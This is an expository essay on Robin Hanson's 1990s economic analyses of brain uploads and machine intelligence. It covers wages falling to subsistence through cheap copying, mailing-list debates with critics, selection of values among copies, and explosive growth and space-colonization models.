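# The economics of brain uploads and machine intelligence in the 1990s, and its later influence

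## The authors, the venues and the economics needed to read them

The economics of machine intelligence is the study of what would happen to wages, population and economic growth if machines could do all, or nearly all, of the jobs that people do. Economists have argued about machines and work for two centuries. In the more extreme modern version of the question, machines replace workers outright, and factories can make more of them as fast as buyers will pay for them. Robin Hanson, an American economist, gave that version much of its present form between 1994 and 2000. He began with the upload, software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Anyone who can run an upload can also copy it, and Hanson argued that cheap copying would push wages down towards the cost of keeping a copy running, while the economy grew fast enough to double in months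 or weeks.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued instead in a 1993 essay that creating superhuman intelligence would bring a sudden break, the "singularity", after which events would be hard or impossible to foresee. Later disputes about how fast AI could transform the economy, and who would hold power afterwards, often go back to the difference between these two views.

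Hanson's upload essay is the only one of his analyses from the mid-1990s, and it contains no equations. His formal models all date from 1998, and he was still revising one of them in December 2000.

### Forerunners

David Ricardo, the English economist, added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles* in 1821, conceding that machines can leave the labourers they replace worse off. Hanson traces his question back to that edition in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the later of his two best-known growth papers. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design an even better machine, setting off what he called an intelligence explosion. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described how a robot surgeon might move a human mind into a computer by replacing the brain with a simulation a little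 at a time.

Moravec later commented on a draft of the upload essay, and Hanson invited both him and Good to a symposium on Vinge's idea in 1998. But neither man had analysed how such machines would affect a labour market as an economist would. Hanson thought this was a general failing. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, a web page that collects his papers, he complains that people who think hard about future technology combine reasonable physics with laughable economics, while professional economists ignore particular technologies when they look more than a few years ahead. He wanted to take an imagined technology as given and apply ordinary economics to it. He hoped to turn the results into a book, and asked on the page whether any publishers were interested.

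### Hanson's background

Robin Hanson came to economics from computing. His curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a physics degree from Irvine in 1981 and master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science from Chicago in 1984. He then worked on machine learning at Lockheed's artificial intelligence centre until 1989 and on Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames research centre until 1993. The whole of *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) rests on the guess that designing an intelligent program from scratch will prove harder than copying a brain. Hanson bases this guess on his years at Lockheed and NASA, which he describes in a footnote as "9 years of A.I. research", and adds that many AI researchers disagree.

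By the time the essay appeared, he had moved to the California Institute of Technology, where he was helping to run economic experiments for the Federal Communications Commission and NASA. Growth theory was neither his specialism nor his job. His 1998 doctoral dissertation was about information in politics (product bans, informed voters, social insurance and persistent disagreement), and from 1997 to 1999 he held a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded the fellowship, and he thanks it in his paper on machine intelligence and growth. All three of his 1998 growth papers cite Robert Barro's textbook *Economic Growth*, which suggests he pitched them at about that level. He joined George Mason University in 1999.

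### A chronology

The argument about copying and poverty predates the essay that made it known. Hanson (1990) posted it as *Down and Out in Nanoland* on 31 December 1990 to sci.nanotech, a moderated internet newsgroup on nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision). He divided the future into three ages. In the first, tiny assemblers make nearly everyone rich. In the second, the assemblers can take a brain apart and rebuild the person in hardware. People who like the idea multiply faster than wealth does, and the average copy ends up near the edge of poverty. In the third, which Hanson found very hard to predict, artificial programs compete with human minds. He called his claim outrageous and asked the group where the argument went wrong.

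The upload essay is dated 8 March 1994 and appeared in the magazine *Extropy* that year. It drops the requirement for nanotechnology, so an upload needs only a computer about as powerful as a brain, a good enough model of how small units such as synapses or cells behave, and a way to read each unit's state and connections. The essay also adds loans, training costs and taxes to the post's analysis. Vinge commented on a draft, so the two men were exchanging ideas well before their public debate.

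The first formal model came four years later. Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) used the supply and demand of investment capital to work out what a technology would have to do to make growth explode. The *Journal of Transhumanism* received the paper on 10 April and published it in June. Hanson concluded that the technology would have to improve almost every form of capital at once, and he found it hard to see how any single invention could do so. He inferred from past trends in saving that very fast growth might arrive in about a century and a half.

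In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to the Extropians mailing list on 5 June, the same month, Hanson (1998) announced a paper on world economic history and said that the economy might switch within 50 years or so to a mode in which it doubled every one month to four years. This forecast was rather different from the one in his investment paper, and he reached it by a different method. In the investment paper he extrapolated a slow rise in saving, whereas in the history paper he assumed that the next jump in the growth rate would resemble earlier ones. Anyone who cites "Hanson in 1998" on the timing of explosive growth therefore has to specify which forecast they mean.

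The history paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, changed as Hanson revised it. Hanson (1998) dates the first version to 11 September 1998, three months after the announcement. In the May 2000 revision, the next doubling time shrank to weeks. Further versions followed in October and, as Hanson (2000), in December.

Meanwhile Hanson was organising the symposium. On 17 August he invited the mailing list to two weeks of open debate (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). He had asked 34 people for comments, among them the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen responded, Vinge replied to them, and the open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September.

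Ten days later, on 30 September, Hanson (1998) told the list that he had "finally" done some formal analysis of uploads and AIs, and that it confirmed simple intuitions. The paper, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, contains the model that economists of AI still cite most readily for its wage result. His own list of papers dates the finished text to October, with "Given" in place of "Assuming" in the title. The text has no revision date, and later literature also cites it under 2001. In it he quotes another forecast from his history paper, a doubling time of one to two years from around 2025.

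### The venues and what review the papers had

*Extropy* was the magazine of the extropians, a circle around the philosopher Max More whose members hoped technology would carry people well past their present lifespans and abilities, an outlook called transhumanism. Hanson credits the circle's mailing list, Extropians, with many of the discussions behind the upload essay, and he announced both of his best-known growth papers there. The list's readers took uploading seriously and knew a good deal about computers. If Hanson was right that such people tended to know little social science, they were better placed to catch a mistake about brains or hardware than one about labour markets.

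The *Journal of Transhumanism* was new when Hanson published in it. According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded it in early 1998, and the World Transhumanist Association published it. It became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* some years later, and copies of Hanson's paper now carry that name. Its first volume held an article by Moravec on when computer hardware would match the brain, and Hanson's investment paper came second. In *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, dated 20 October 1998, Hanson (1998) introduced himself as the new chief editor, said that the journal used peer review and had published two articles so far, and asked for qualified volunteers.

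Hanson makes no such claim for his own article. In his curriculum vitae he marks each publication as peer reviewed, edited or other, and gives its citation count as of April 2022. The entries for his relevant pieces from the 1990s are as follows.

| Text | First appearance | Hanson's mark | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson on uploads | *Extropy*, 1994 | edited | 78 |
| Hanson on investment and explosive growth | *Journal of Transhumanism*, June 1998 | edited | 12 |
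| Hanson's symposium on Vinge | *Extropy*, October 1998 | edited | 39 |
| Hanson on growth modes | his website, 1998 | other | 93 |
| Hanson on growth with machine intelligence | his website, 1998 | other | 69 |

None of the five is marked as peer reviewed. The two papers he posted only on his website have been cited far more than the one published in a journal, and they supply most of the numbers that later writers argue about. The lack of referees matters less for the algebra, which is short enough for a patient reader to check by hand. A specialist referee would have had more to say about the choice of assumptions and, in the history paper, the estimates of population going back two million years.

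### The economic terms

An **upload** differs from an ordinary AI program in that nobody has to understand how it thinks. Hanson compares uploading to moving a program onto a new type of computer, which requires knowing the program's language but not how the program works. An upload of a contract lawyer, for example, would draft contracts as she does even if no one could explain how. **Machine intelligence** is the broader term for any machine, upload or AI, that can do a human worker's job.

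The **marginal product** of a worker is the extra output from adding one more worker. If nine bakers make 900 loaves a day and ten make 960, the marginal product of the tenth baker is 60 loaves, although the ten bakers average 96 each. In a competitive market, the wage settles at the value of those 60 loaves, because no bakery will pay more for another baker and rival bakeries will bid up any lower wage. The marginal product usually falls as more workers of the same kind share the same equipment, so a sudden supply of copied workers could lower wages even if every copy is excellent at the job.

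A machine is a **complement** to a worker if it raises the worker's marginal product, and a **substitute** if it lowers it. In Hanson's example, carriages complemented horses by making them more valuable, and cars later substituted for them. The same machine can be both at once. A computer that takes over a firm's bookkeeping replaces the bookkeeper, but it also makes the manager's decisions more valuable because they are based on better accounts. Hanson's model of machine intelligence depends on machines being both complements and substitutes.

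An economy is **Malthusian**, after Thomas Malthus, when population grows as fast as output allows, which keeps income per head near subsistence. In such an economy, a better plough increases the number of farmers but hardly raises their incomes. Hanson thinks this was normal for most of human history. People escaped it when output began to grow faster than population. Uploads could bring it back, because factories could in principle make new workers as quickly as they make anything else. Subsistence for an upload means roughly the price of its hardware, energy and upkeep, which could be much less than the cost of meeting a human body's needs.

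Growth rates and **doubling times** are two ways of stating the same speed. The quantity in question is usually world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. If it grows at a constant rate $r$, then after $t$ years it has gone from $Y_0$ to $Y_0 e^{rt}$. It has doubled when $e^{rT} = 2$, so the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{r} \approx \frac{0.693}{r}.$$

At 4.3% a year, Hanson's growth rate for an economy without machine intelligence, the formula gives a doubling time of 0.693/0.043, or about 16 years. At 45%, his rate with machine intelligence, it gives 1.54 years, or about 18 months. These rates are instantaneous, meaning that growth compounds continuously. This makes little difference at 4.3%, but an economy growing at an instantaneous 45% is about 57% larger after a year. The formula also works for decline. Computer prices that halve every two years,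 as Hanson assumes, fall at an instantaneous rate of about 35% a year. In the fastest scenarios, annual rates become very hard to interpret. An economy that doubled every two weeks would have an instantaneous growth rate of about 1,800% a year and, if that growth continued, would be about 67 million times larger after twelve months.

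## Why cheap copying would push wages to subsistence

Hanson's 1994 wage argument depends on the order in which technologies arrive. He guessed that AI would prove harder than uploading, so he expected a time when people could afford a machine with the raw power of a brain but nobody knew how to program it to think. Until the first upload, humans would still do most of the work, though perhaps with extraordinary tools. A substantial fall in human labour would therefore cause a substantial fall in output, and most of the world's wealth would be people's ability to earn. Wages would thus be high when uploading became possible, perhaps very high by present standards.

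High wages would give investors a reason to pay for the first upload. Since uploading requires no theory of how thought works, it could become possible while AI research was still stalled. Early uploads might have only crude eyes, ears and fingers, but Hanson thought they could still earn a living in trades where those were enough, such as writing novels or doing mathematics. Some people would doubt that an upload felt anything, but an employer could hire one to draft a contract without settling that question.

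A human worker takes about two decades to raise and then needs training, but a copy of a trained upload can start work at once because it remembers everything the original knew when it was copied. A new copy needs only a brain and body to run on, and somebody to pay for them.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an upload who practises contract law and does not care whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and the painting on her wall, and the copy would start without them. Hanson supposes she would agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

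If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy does not need a gift. It can start life in debt, having borrowed the price of its own brain and body, and still find life worth living after the repayments. Hanson uses no symbols here, but the condition is easy to write down. Let $w$ be the yearly wage, $L$ the yearly repayment and $m$ the lowest income on which she thinks life worthwhile. She agrees to the copy whenever

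$$w \geq m + L.$$

The lender might be the original or an outside investor, and Hanson thought the deal might look more like a joint investment than a simple loan. If the original has feelings about her copies, such as liking their company and disliking their competition, those feelings shift $m$.

Each new copy increases the supply of lawyers and so lowers the wage $w$ slightly. Another copy is worth making as long as $w$ is above $m + L$, so copying stops when $w$ falls to $m + L$.

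Hanson argues that wages would fall even if most uploads found this reasoning repellent and refused to follow it. A few willing uploads are enough, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. In an ordinary labour market, a lawyer who will work for a tenth of the usual fee fills only one job, so she barely affects what other lawyers earn. An upload with the same attitude can be copied to fill every job in the trade. The wage then falls to about the lowest that any one competent upload will accept, even if the typical lawyer wants much more. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the old ones would be out of work, and a large fraction of the total would be copies of one person. Hanson measures the wage per unit of work produced, since an upload running at ten times human speed does ten times as much in a day.

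He expected this to take time. People learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, and the first uploads would have to learn from humans working at human speed. Lacking an ordinary body would also be a handicap, so he thought janitors' jobs would stay safe longer than programmers'. If no upload knew a trade, investors could lend a copy the money to learn it.

In the lawyer's story, wages fall only to the lowest wage that some capable upload will accept, which is still above subsistence. Hanson concedes that few people today who would make productive uploads would work for bare survival. He argues that wages would fall the rest of the way as the copies' values changed, with those most willing to work for little becoming most of the population. Subsistence, in his sense, is the point at which any further cut to an upload's living standard would reduce its output so much that it could not afford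 even the lower standard.

### The wage as a sum of costs

Hanson later described the end point as a sum of costs. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he called uploads "ems", short for emulations, and said that the wage in each type of job must fall to

$$w = h + \frac{C}{N} + p.$$

Here $h$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one brain, $C$ is the cost of training an em for the job, $N$ is the number of trained copies, and $p$ is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Hanson had accepted a simpler version years earlier on a mailing list, where Robert Bradbury, a persistent critic, suggested that the price of labour should fall to roughly the cost of hardware plus energy. In *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, Hanson (2000) agreed that it would once enough competitors had entered.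 The first upload company might own patents or other intellectual property that kept wages higher until rivals found substitutes.

*Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over* (Hanson 2000) compares hiring a human for $50,000 a year with hiring an upload for $500. The following illustration uses those salaries, but its other figures are invented. Suppose a million human contract lawyers earn $50,000 each. An upload's hardware and electricity cost $500 a year, training one in contract law costs the equivalent of $100,000 a year, and the premium is $20. A single upload would have to earn $100,520 a year, about twice a human's salary, so nobody would train one. If three copies shared the training cost, each would have to earn $33,853, which is less than a human earns. The figure falls to $1,520 with a hundred copies and $520.10 with a million.

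What each lawyer can earn depends on how many are working. Suppose clients spend $50 billion a year on contract lawyers, whatever the price.

| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Excess over the $520 cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (all human) | $50,000 | $49,480 |
| 2 million | $25,000 | $24,480 |
| 10 million | $5,000 | $4,480 |
| 50 million | $1,000 | $480 |
| about 96 million | $520 | none |

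As long as the last column shows an excess, someone can profit by making another copy. By the bottom row, nearly all lawyers are uploads, because no human can live on $520 a year.

The assumption about clients' spending affects the number of lawyers far more than it affects the wage. If a 1% fall in price led clients to buy only 0.5% more work, copying would stop at about 10 million lawyers. If it led them to buy 2% more, copying would continue until there were about 9 billion. The wage ends up at about $520 either way, because a copy costs the same to make and run however many there are. If hardware became more expensive as demand for it grew, wages would settle higher, but uploads would be no better off, because $h$ would have risen too and the extra would go to the owners of chip factories and power stations.

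Training costs raise wages more in a small field. If the world needed only 50 experts in an obscure branch of law, each would have to earn $2,520 to cover the same training bill.

### Population growth against economic growth

The same argument works for the whole economy, which could become Malthusian again. If output doubles every $T_Y$ years and population every $T_P$ years, the growth rate of income per head is

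$$g = \ln 2 \left( \frac{1}{T_Y} - \frac{1}{T_P} \right).$$

In *Re: Uploaded memories*, a mailing list message of 8 December 1999, Hanson (1999) estimated that the economy had doubled about every 15 years for the last few hundred years, faster than people could produce highly trained children, so incomes rose. For many millennia before that, it had doubled about every 900 years, and populations could easily grow faster, which kept incomes near subsistence. He predicted that with uploads, population could again grow faster than the economy, even if the economy doubled every year.

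In 2009 Hanson put median world income at roughly five times subsistence, in remarks quoted by the economics website Econlib (2009). Suppose, for illustration, that output doubled every year and the number of workers every six months. Income per head would halve each year, falling from five times subsistence to subsistence in about two years and four months. After that, the number of workers could grow no faster than output, since lenders would not finance copies who could not earn enough to cover their upkeep. Hanson added in the same remarks that incomes must eventually fall even without uploads, once the economy grows more slowly than people can multiply.

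Keith Henson, a founder of the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space, had already compared the growth rates of population and industry on the nanotechnology newsgroup where Hanson first tried out his argument. In *MegaScale Engineering and Nanotechnology*, Henson (1989) estimated that human populations need at least 15 years or so to double and that industry in developed countries took about 20. Self-copying machines might cut industry's doubling time to a year or less. Henson concluded that people would become almost arbitrarily wealthy, provided that human populations were still limited to slower doubling times. Hanson, who thanks Henson in the 1994 essay for earlier discussions, predicts poverty for most copies because uploading removes that limit on population growth.

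Hanson (1999) wrote in the same thread that he saw "very little chance" that typical incomes would be well above subsistence if copying were cheap and fast. But he added that someone who limited their own copying might turn a nest egg into a fortune and leave a few very rich descendants.

### Willing copies and the demand for them

List members raised several objections to the argument in December 1999 and July 2000. Bradbury asked why he would let anyone copy his skills if the copies would then put him out of work. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Upload Economics*, replied that competition always produces losers, but that in simple standard models the winners gain more than the losers lose, so transfers could in principle leave everyone better off. He admitted that governments typically do not arrange such transfers, and said that people could protect themselves by diversifying their assets. His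 reply addresses whether Bradbury should welcome copying, but the wage forecast does not depend on Bradbury's consent, only on some other people with similar skills agreeing to be copied.

Wages would fall to subsistence only if there were more than one family of copies and the families competed. Hanson (2000) thought that someone could make a first upload for less than $1 billion, and that the first few thousand uploads, or perhaps the first few tens, would come to dominate the upload economy. A group that small could fix prices more easily than a large one. The 1994 essay describes how a family of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, and charge well above cost to recover what it spent on training. If one family held all the good contract lawyers, the premium $p$ could be large for as long as no rival could train.

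Billy Brown (1999) disagreed with Hanson's picture of the workforce, suggesting that one mind might do thousands of jobs at once, with simple software handling the easiest ones, and that a mind which kept upgrading itself could enjoy a rising standard of living. Hanson (1999) doubted that people or uploads could do several jobs at once. In a 1990 newsgroup post, he had guessed that a single mind directing a billion digging machines would mine an asteroid less well than a thousand or a million minds with half as many machines. He also said that multitasking would change little even if it were possible, because he was assuming a "very low and flat supply curve" for labour. This means that extra computers are quick and cheap to make and do not become more expensive as factories make more of them, so demand affects the number of workers but not their wage.

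Brown's upgraded mind could stay rich only if it were hard to copy. If anyone could duplicate it as cheaply as any other program, its earnings would fall to the cost of its larger hardware. Brown also objected that an economy made up mostly of services and information might grow as fast as uploads could multiply. Hanson answered that people could keep up with demand at any growth rate by devoting enough of the economy to building computer factories. That seems right if the factories' inputs stay cheap, in which case the wage forecast depends very little on the growth rate.

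The following July, Brown (2000) objected in *Upload Economics* that Hanson had looked only at supply, and that uploads' own spending would support wages. Hanson (2000) replied that his formal growth model included this effect and gave the same result. A list member who signed as xgl (2000) was more optimistic than Brown, reasoning that if each added mind produces more than it consumes, people must on average get richer, and falling wages are "at best a phase". But the wage depends on what the last worker adds, as with the bakers, rather than on average output. Copying continues until the last copy adds only about enough to pay for itself. Earlier copies may have added much more, but competition gives them all the same wage, and the surplus goes to customers and to the owners of whatever remains scarce.

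Brown had a deeper doubt about the cost of copying. If uploads existed in 2000, he wrote, copying one would cost millions of dollars and take a team of specialists weeks or months, and a world that could copy minds like text files would also be close to redesigning them. Hanson agreed that scanning a brain would take a lot of work, but said that copying the resulting software onto identical hardware should be easy. His argument about copying is stronger than Brown's, but his reply about redesign is less convincing. He said only that by Brown's reasoning nobody could discuss any future technology. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect a long interval between the first cheap copies and the first redesigned minds, which is the period the forecast is about.

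### Too many identical workers

A million copies of one person may share the same blind spots. Hanson granted in 1994 that this could put them at a disadvantage in work where creativity is valued. But he thought sameness might be an advantage in contract law, because a client who had been happy with one copy would know what to expect from the next.

Bradbury asked what good 15,000 copies of one accountant would do him when he wanted workers who learned new skills faster than humans. Hanson replied that if humans earn a lot, an upload only has to be as good as a human to earn as much. He thought rapid change would make adaptability more valuable and spread wages out among both humans and uploads, but did not see how this helped Bradbury's case. Anders Sandberg, another list member, expected most of the work of settling the solar system to be routine and to need relatively few uploads. Hanson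 interpreted this as a prediction of less demand for intelligent labour in general, which he thought unlikely.

Copying would also lower the pay for rare talent. Today a brilliant lawyer can charge a lot because there is only one of her. In a passage quoted by Econlib from his later book, *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that even the most skilled ems would be as plentiful as any other kind, so pay would compensate for the cost of training but not much for other differences. Employers who now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them, and fewer janitors. This only partly answers the diversity objection, since copies of one excellent accountant would still make the same mistakes. Investors would have to upload several, which would raise costs somewhat but not restore the old scarcity.

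### Bans and restrictions

Hanson expected voters who object to foreign competition for jobs to object much more to "machine-people" with strange values, and he thought a government might forbid uploading or limit copying. He argued in 1994 that without a world government, or strong agreements among many countries, some country would go ahead, and that some people would make copies in secret whatever the law. Delay could also make matters worse. Hardware would keep improving, so the first uploads would be cheaper to copy and run faster, which would increase their early lead. He advised politicians to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of restricting the technology.

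Hal Finney, who had commented on drafts of the essay, objected in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over* (Finney 2000) that uploads with legal rights might be much less profitable for companies. He added that if scanning killed the person, the law would have to change a great deal before a company could do it for profit. He also thought that people would vote for restrictions before they let uploads take their jobs. Hanson (2000) accepted that this was plausible, along with many other scenarios. He thought the outcome would depend on whether voters had enough assets besides their wages to gain from the change, and on how hard other countries would try to stop a country that allowed uploads and made most of its citizens rich.

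When Bradbury suggested that environmentalists might persuade customers to prefer services from real people, Hanson called the idea crazy. He wrote that such preferences can change things at the margins but would not hold when the choice was between $50,000 and $500. In the io9 interview, he similarly argued that minimum wages could keep pay up but would handicap any place that set them. The further they rose above the market wage, the more employers would use hidden copies to evade them, and only draconian enforcement might stop that.

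These replies are weaker than the ones about supply and demand. They show that a ban in one country would probably fail, but a ban might last a long time if the main powers agreed on it and watched the factories that made the hardware. The wage argument doesn't rule this out. Hanson's forecast describes what would happen if governments mostly left the market alone.

### Whether the copies would have good lives

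Finney raised a different worry the next day. Hanson had said in the 1994 essay that poorer copies were not bad from the uploads' own point of view, since their choices showed that they preferred many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents choose children over a life of leisure. Finney (2000) thought this did not follow, because every upload might prefer a world in which a thousand copies earned a million dollars each to one in which a million copies earned a thousand dollars each, yet still find it worthwhile to make one or two more copies. These individually sensible choices would together lead to an outcome that none of the uploads wanted.

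Hanson (2000) replied that the harm Finney described was a pecuniary externality, a loss that one seller causes others by bringing down the price. A baker who undercuts the bakery next door, for example, moves money from that bakery to its customers but, unlike a polluter, destroys nothing of value. In Finney's example, the lawyers as a group earn $1 billion either way, and clients get a thousand times as many lawyers for that money. Hanson argued that there was therefore no net loss, and that anyone who still objected must want to maximize wealth per head, however few people that leaves. He added that some redistribution of the gains would leave everyone better off, upload or not.

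The reply is standard economics, but it leaves most of Finney's question open. He had asked whether the riches came from transferring value from the copies to other people, not whether clients would gain. He had also asked what would happen if uploads counted equally when governments shared out wealth. Hanson's own account suggests that the first suspicion is largely right, because he expected ordinary people to gain partly by owning shares in the firms that lent to uploads. He also admitted in a footnote that a tax on uploads would, counted per copy, take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Paying every upload an income instead would make it more profitable to create uploads, and unless the state also limited copying, their numbers would rise until the benefit had largely gone.

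For a copy that would not otherwise exist, "better off" also means that a poor life is better than none. The contract lawyer is supposed to guarantee this by agreeing only if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. But she has to decide in advance, and the copy bears the consequences if she misjudges the market. In Hanson's 1990 post, poor copies have most of their capital tied up in their bodies and manage the rest carefully because they fear a bankruptcy that would erase them. Hanson (1999) mentions copies who borrow to be created, rent their hardware, and are evicted from it when they cannot pay.

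Uploads might also be copied without their consent. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves might steal one upload and force millions of copies into slavery. He told io9 that supply and demand set wages but do not determine whether ems would be slaves or free citizens. He thought slavery would offer little profit, though, because wages would be so close to subsistence.

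## Selection among copies and the loss of values that do not pay

Wages fall to subsistence only if copies willing to live on little come to outnumber the rest. In his 1994 essay, Hanson describes this as a return of Darwinian evolution, acting on people's values, by which he means all their preferences, desires and moral convictions.

Among ordinary humans such selection is slow. Incomes have been rising for only about a dozen generations, and the world has changed too quickly in that time for inherited values to keep up. Hanson treats declining populations in Europe as a temporary effect of this lag. To illustrate the very long run, he points to the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families had averaged nine children for a century. If all those children stayed and had equally large families, the ninth generation of a community of 10,000 would number more than seven billion,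 a little over two centuries later. In practice some children leave and adopt outside values. Hanson thinks this could only postpone the outcome, because resistance to outside ideas can also pass from parent to child.

### How copying speeds selection up

Uploads buy their copies, so a lineage (one upload and all the copies descended from her) can grow as fast as its funds allow. A copy also starts with every conviction the original held when copied, unlike a human child, who gets only part of their outlook from their parents.

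Lenders would speed up this selection further. Biological evolution relies on blind variation, but investors can look for the borrowers most likely to repay, and Hanson expected them to seek out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". If, for example, one trained lawyer in a thousand would work for $520 a year, a lender could look for her instead of waiting for such a person to evolve. If her copies then doubled in number every six months, there would be about a million of them after ten years.

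Selection among people who already differ could therefore be very quick. After that, Hanson thought, selection could go no faster than new differences appeared, as uploads' values drifted with age or adjusted to hardship. He mentioned that someone might speed this up with drugs or even torture, restarting each experiment from the same state. He did not advocate this, and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. Members of a million-copy family might also try hard to differ from one another, as he said identical twins do when they grow up together.

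### What would survive

Hanson expected willingness to work for low wages to spread first, but he did not think selection would favour poverty for its own sake. Because lineages have to buy their copies, he expected the long-run winners to be those whose values lead them to earn the greatest return on all their investments, including copies, skills and leisure. An upload who is reluctant to copy herself leaves profitable investments to others, and her lineage's share of the world's wealth shrinks. If she instead makes copies simply because she likes having them around, her lineage will be larger for a while, but many of the copies will not earn back what they cost. Hanson predicted that such a lineage would eventually fall behind in both wealth and population.

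By the same reasoning, Hanson expected uploads to give up "frills", which he defined as consumption that does not contribute proportionally to long-term productivity. A lawyer's holiday is not a frill if it improves the rest of the year's work enough to pay for itself. He thought the wish for children would be among the hardest desires to change. Early upload technology probably could not create a baby's brain or model how a child's brain develops. Even later, children would rarely repay their cost because trained adults would be so cheap to copy.

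Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to make and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $20,000. If it fails, its money runs out and its landlord evicts it from its hardware. Many people would refuse to become that copy. A lineage that makes a thousand such copies, each in a separate venture, spends $1 million and can expect about $2 million back and roughly 900 evictions. Hanson expected selection to favour people who see eviction as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only what had happened since the last copy was made.

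The lineage would still avoid risking its whole fortune at once. If it bet everything ten times in a row, each time with an even chance of tripling its money or losing it all, its chance of surviving would be less than one in a thousand. In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to the Extropians list, Hanson (1997) reported a result by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley that fits this pattern. Asexual reproduction selects for investors who are as patient as possible, hold accurate beliefs, and value wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling counts the same and total ruin is infinitely bad. Hanson contrasted these cautious investors with the impatient young men who dominate science fiction.

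### Hansson and Stuart's equilibrium

The 1994 essay relies on Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), published in the *American Economic Review*, for the claim that selection shapes values in this way. The paper models an economy in which population depends on people's choices and people inherit their preferences. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that make them biologically fittest given the resources available, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People act as though they were adding up the wellbeing of their own and all later generations, giving each generation equal weight.

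Economists call the resulting pattern of saving the golden rule. In a simple version that ignores wear and tear, let $k$ be the equipment each person works with, $f(k)$ the output it yields, and $n$ the growth rate of the population. Keeping newcomers as well equipped as everyone else costs $nk$ per head, which leaves each person

$$c = f(k) - nk$$

to consume. This is largest when $f'(k) = n$, that is, when one more unit of equipment adds just enough output to equip the extra people. If people save less, their descendants lack equipment. If they save more, every generation gives up more to maintain its equipment than it gains from having it.

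Real people do not seem to have reached this equilibrium. The economics writer Jason Collins notes that saving in developed Western countries is well below the golden-rule level, though some Asian countries are closer to it and by some accounts above it. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, also reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate how heavily people should discount the future, and points out that their upper estimate assumes evolution can respond in a few centuries. Hanson needed selection to reach the equilibrium quickly, and he relied on copying for that speed.

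### Two lineages

A small example shows how much the speed of the economy matters. Two lineages start with equal wealth and earn the same return $r$. One reinvests all its income, while the other reinvests nine tenths and spends a fraction $c = 0.1$ on frills. After $t$ years their wealth has grown by factors of $e^{rt}$ and $e^{(1-c)rt}$, and the spenders' share of the total is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{crt}}.$$

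The first two rows below use the growth rates Hanson gave for economies without and with machine intelligence.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Spenders' share after 100 years | Time until their share is about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% a year | 16 years | 39% | about 1,050 years |
| 45% a year | 18 months | 1% | about 100 years |
| about 1,800% a year | two weeks | practically none | about 2.5 years |

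The spenders' share falls to 1% after about 65 doublings, however long those take. (If income compounded once a year instead of continuously, their share after a century at 45% would be about 4%.) At ordinary growth rates, a taste for frills could survive for many centuries before selection reduced it much, and by then everything else about the economy would probably have changed.

The example also quantifies Hanson's definition of a frill. If spending a tenth of their income raised the spenders' return from 45% to 50%, their wealth would grow at 0.9 × 50%, or 45%, and they would not fall behind.

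The spenders' wealth has still multiplied by about 390 quadrillion after a century at 45%. The 1994 essay says readers who do not want many copies can expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". The spenders' relative loss becomes serious only when everyone is bidding for something that does not grow with the economy, such as land or sunlight. One per cent of the money then buys about one per cent of the sunlight. That would still be far more energy than humanity uses today, but the share keeps shrinking as long as the other lineage saves more.

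### Selection at the edge of space

Hanson saw harsher selection in the settlement of space, where whoever arrives first takes everything. In *The Great Filter*, first drafted in August 1996, he cited Hansson and Stuart and predicted that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce would be outnumbered. Hanson (1998) modelled this idea in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*.

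The colonists in the model send out small craft called seeds. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star with usable material around it, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an oasis before reaching it, that colonies are free to follow their own values, and that those values vary or mutate enough for selection to act on them.

Let $R$ be the resources a colony has available for seeds and $C$ the cost of one seed, so that it launches $R/C$ of them. If $A$ seeds have to leave for one to survive the journey, the expected number of new colonies is

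$$G = \frac{R}{CA}.$$

Suppose that $G$ is 2 at the frontier, where plenty of empty oases lie ahead. Some colonists could then leave a little earlier with fewer seeds, still replace themselves, and get ahead of their neighbours. Their descendants would become the new frontier. Others could do the same to them, and this would go on until no colony had anything to spare. If seeds travel a distance $x$ and the time from one landing to the next is $T$, the strategy that survives solves

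$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \geq 1.$$

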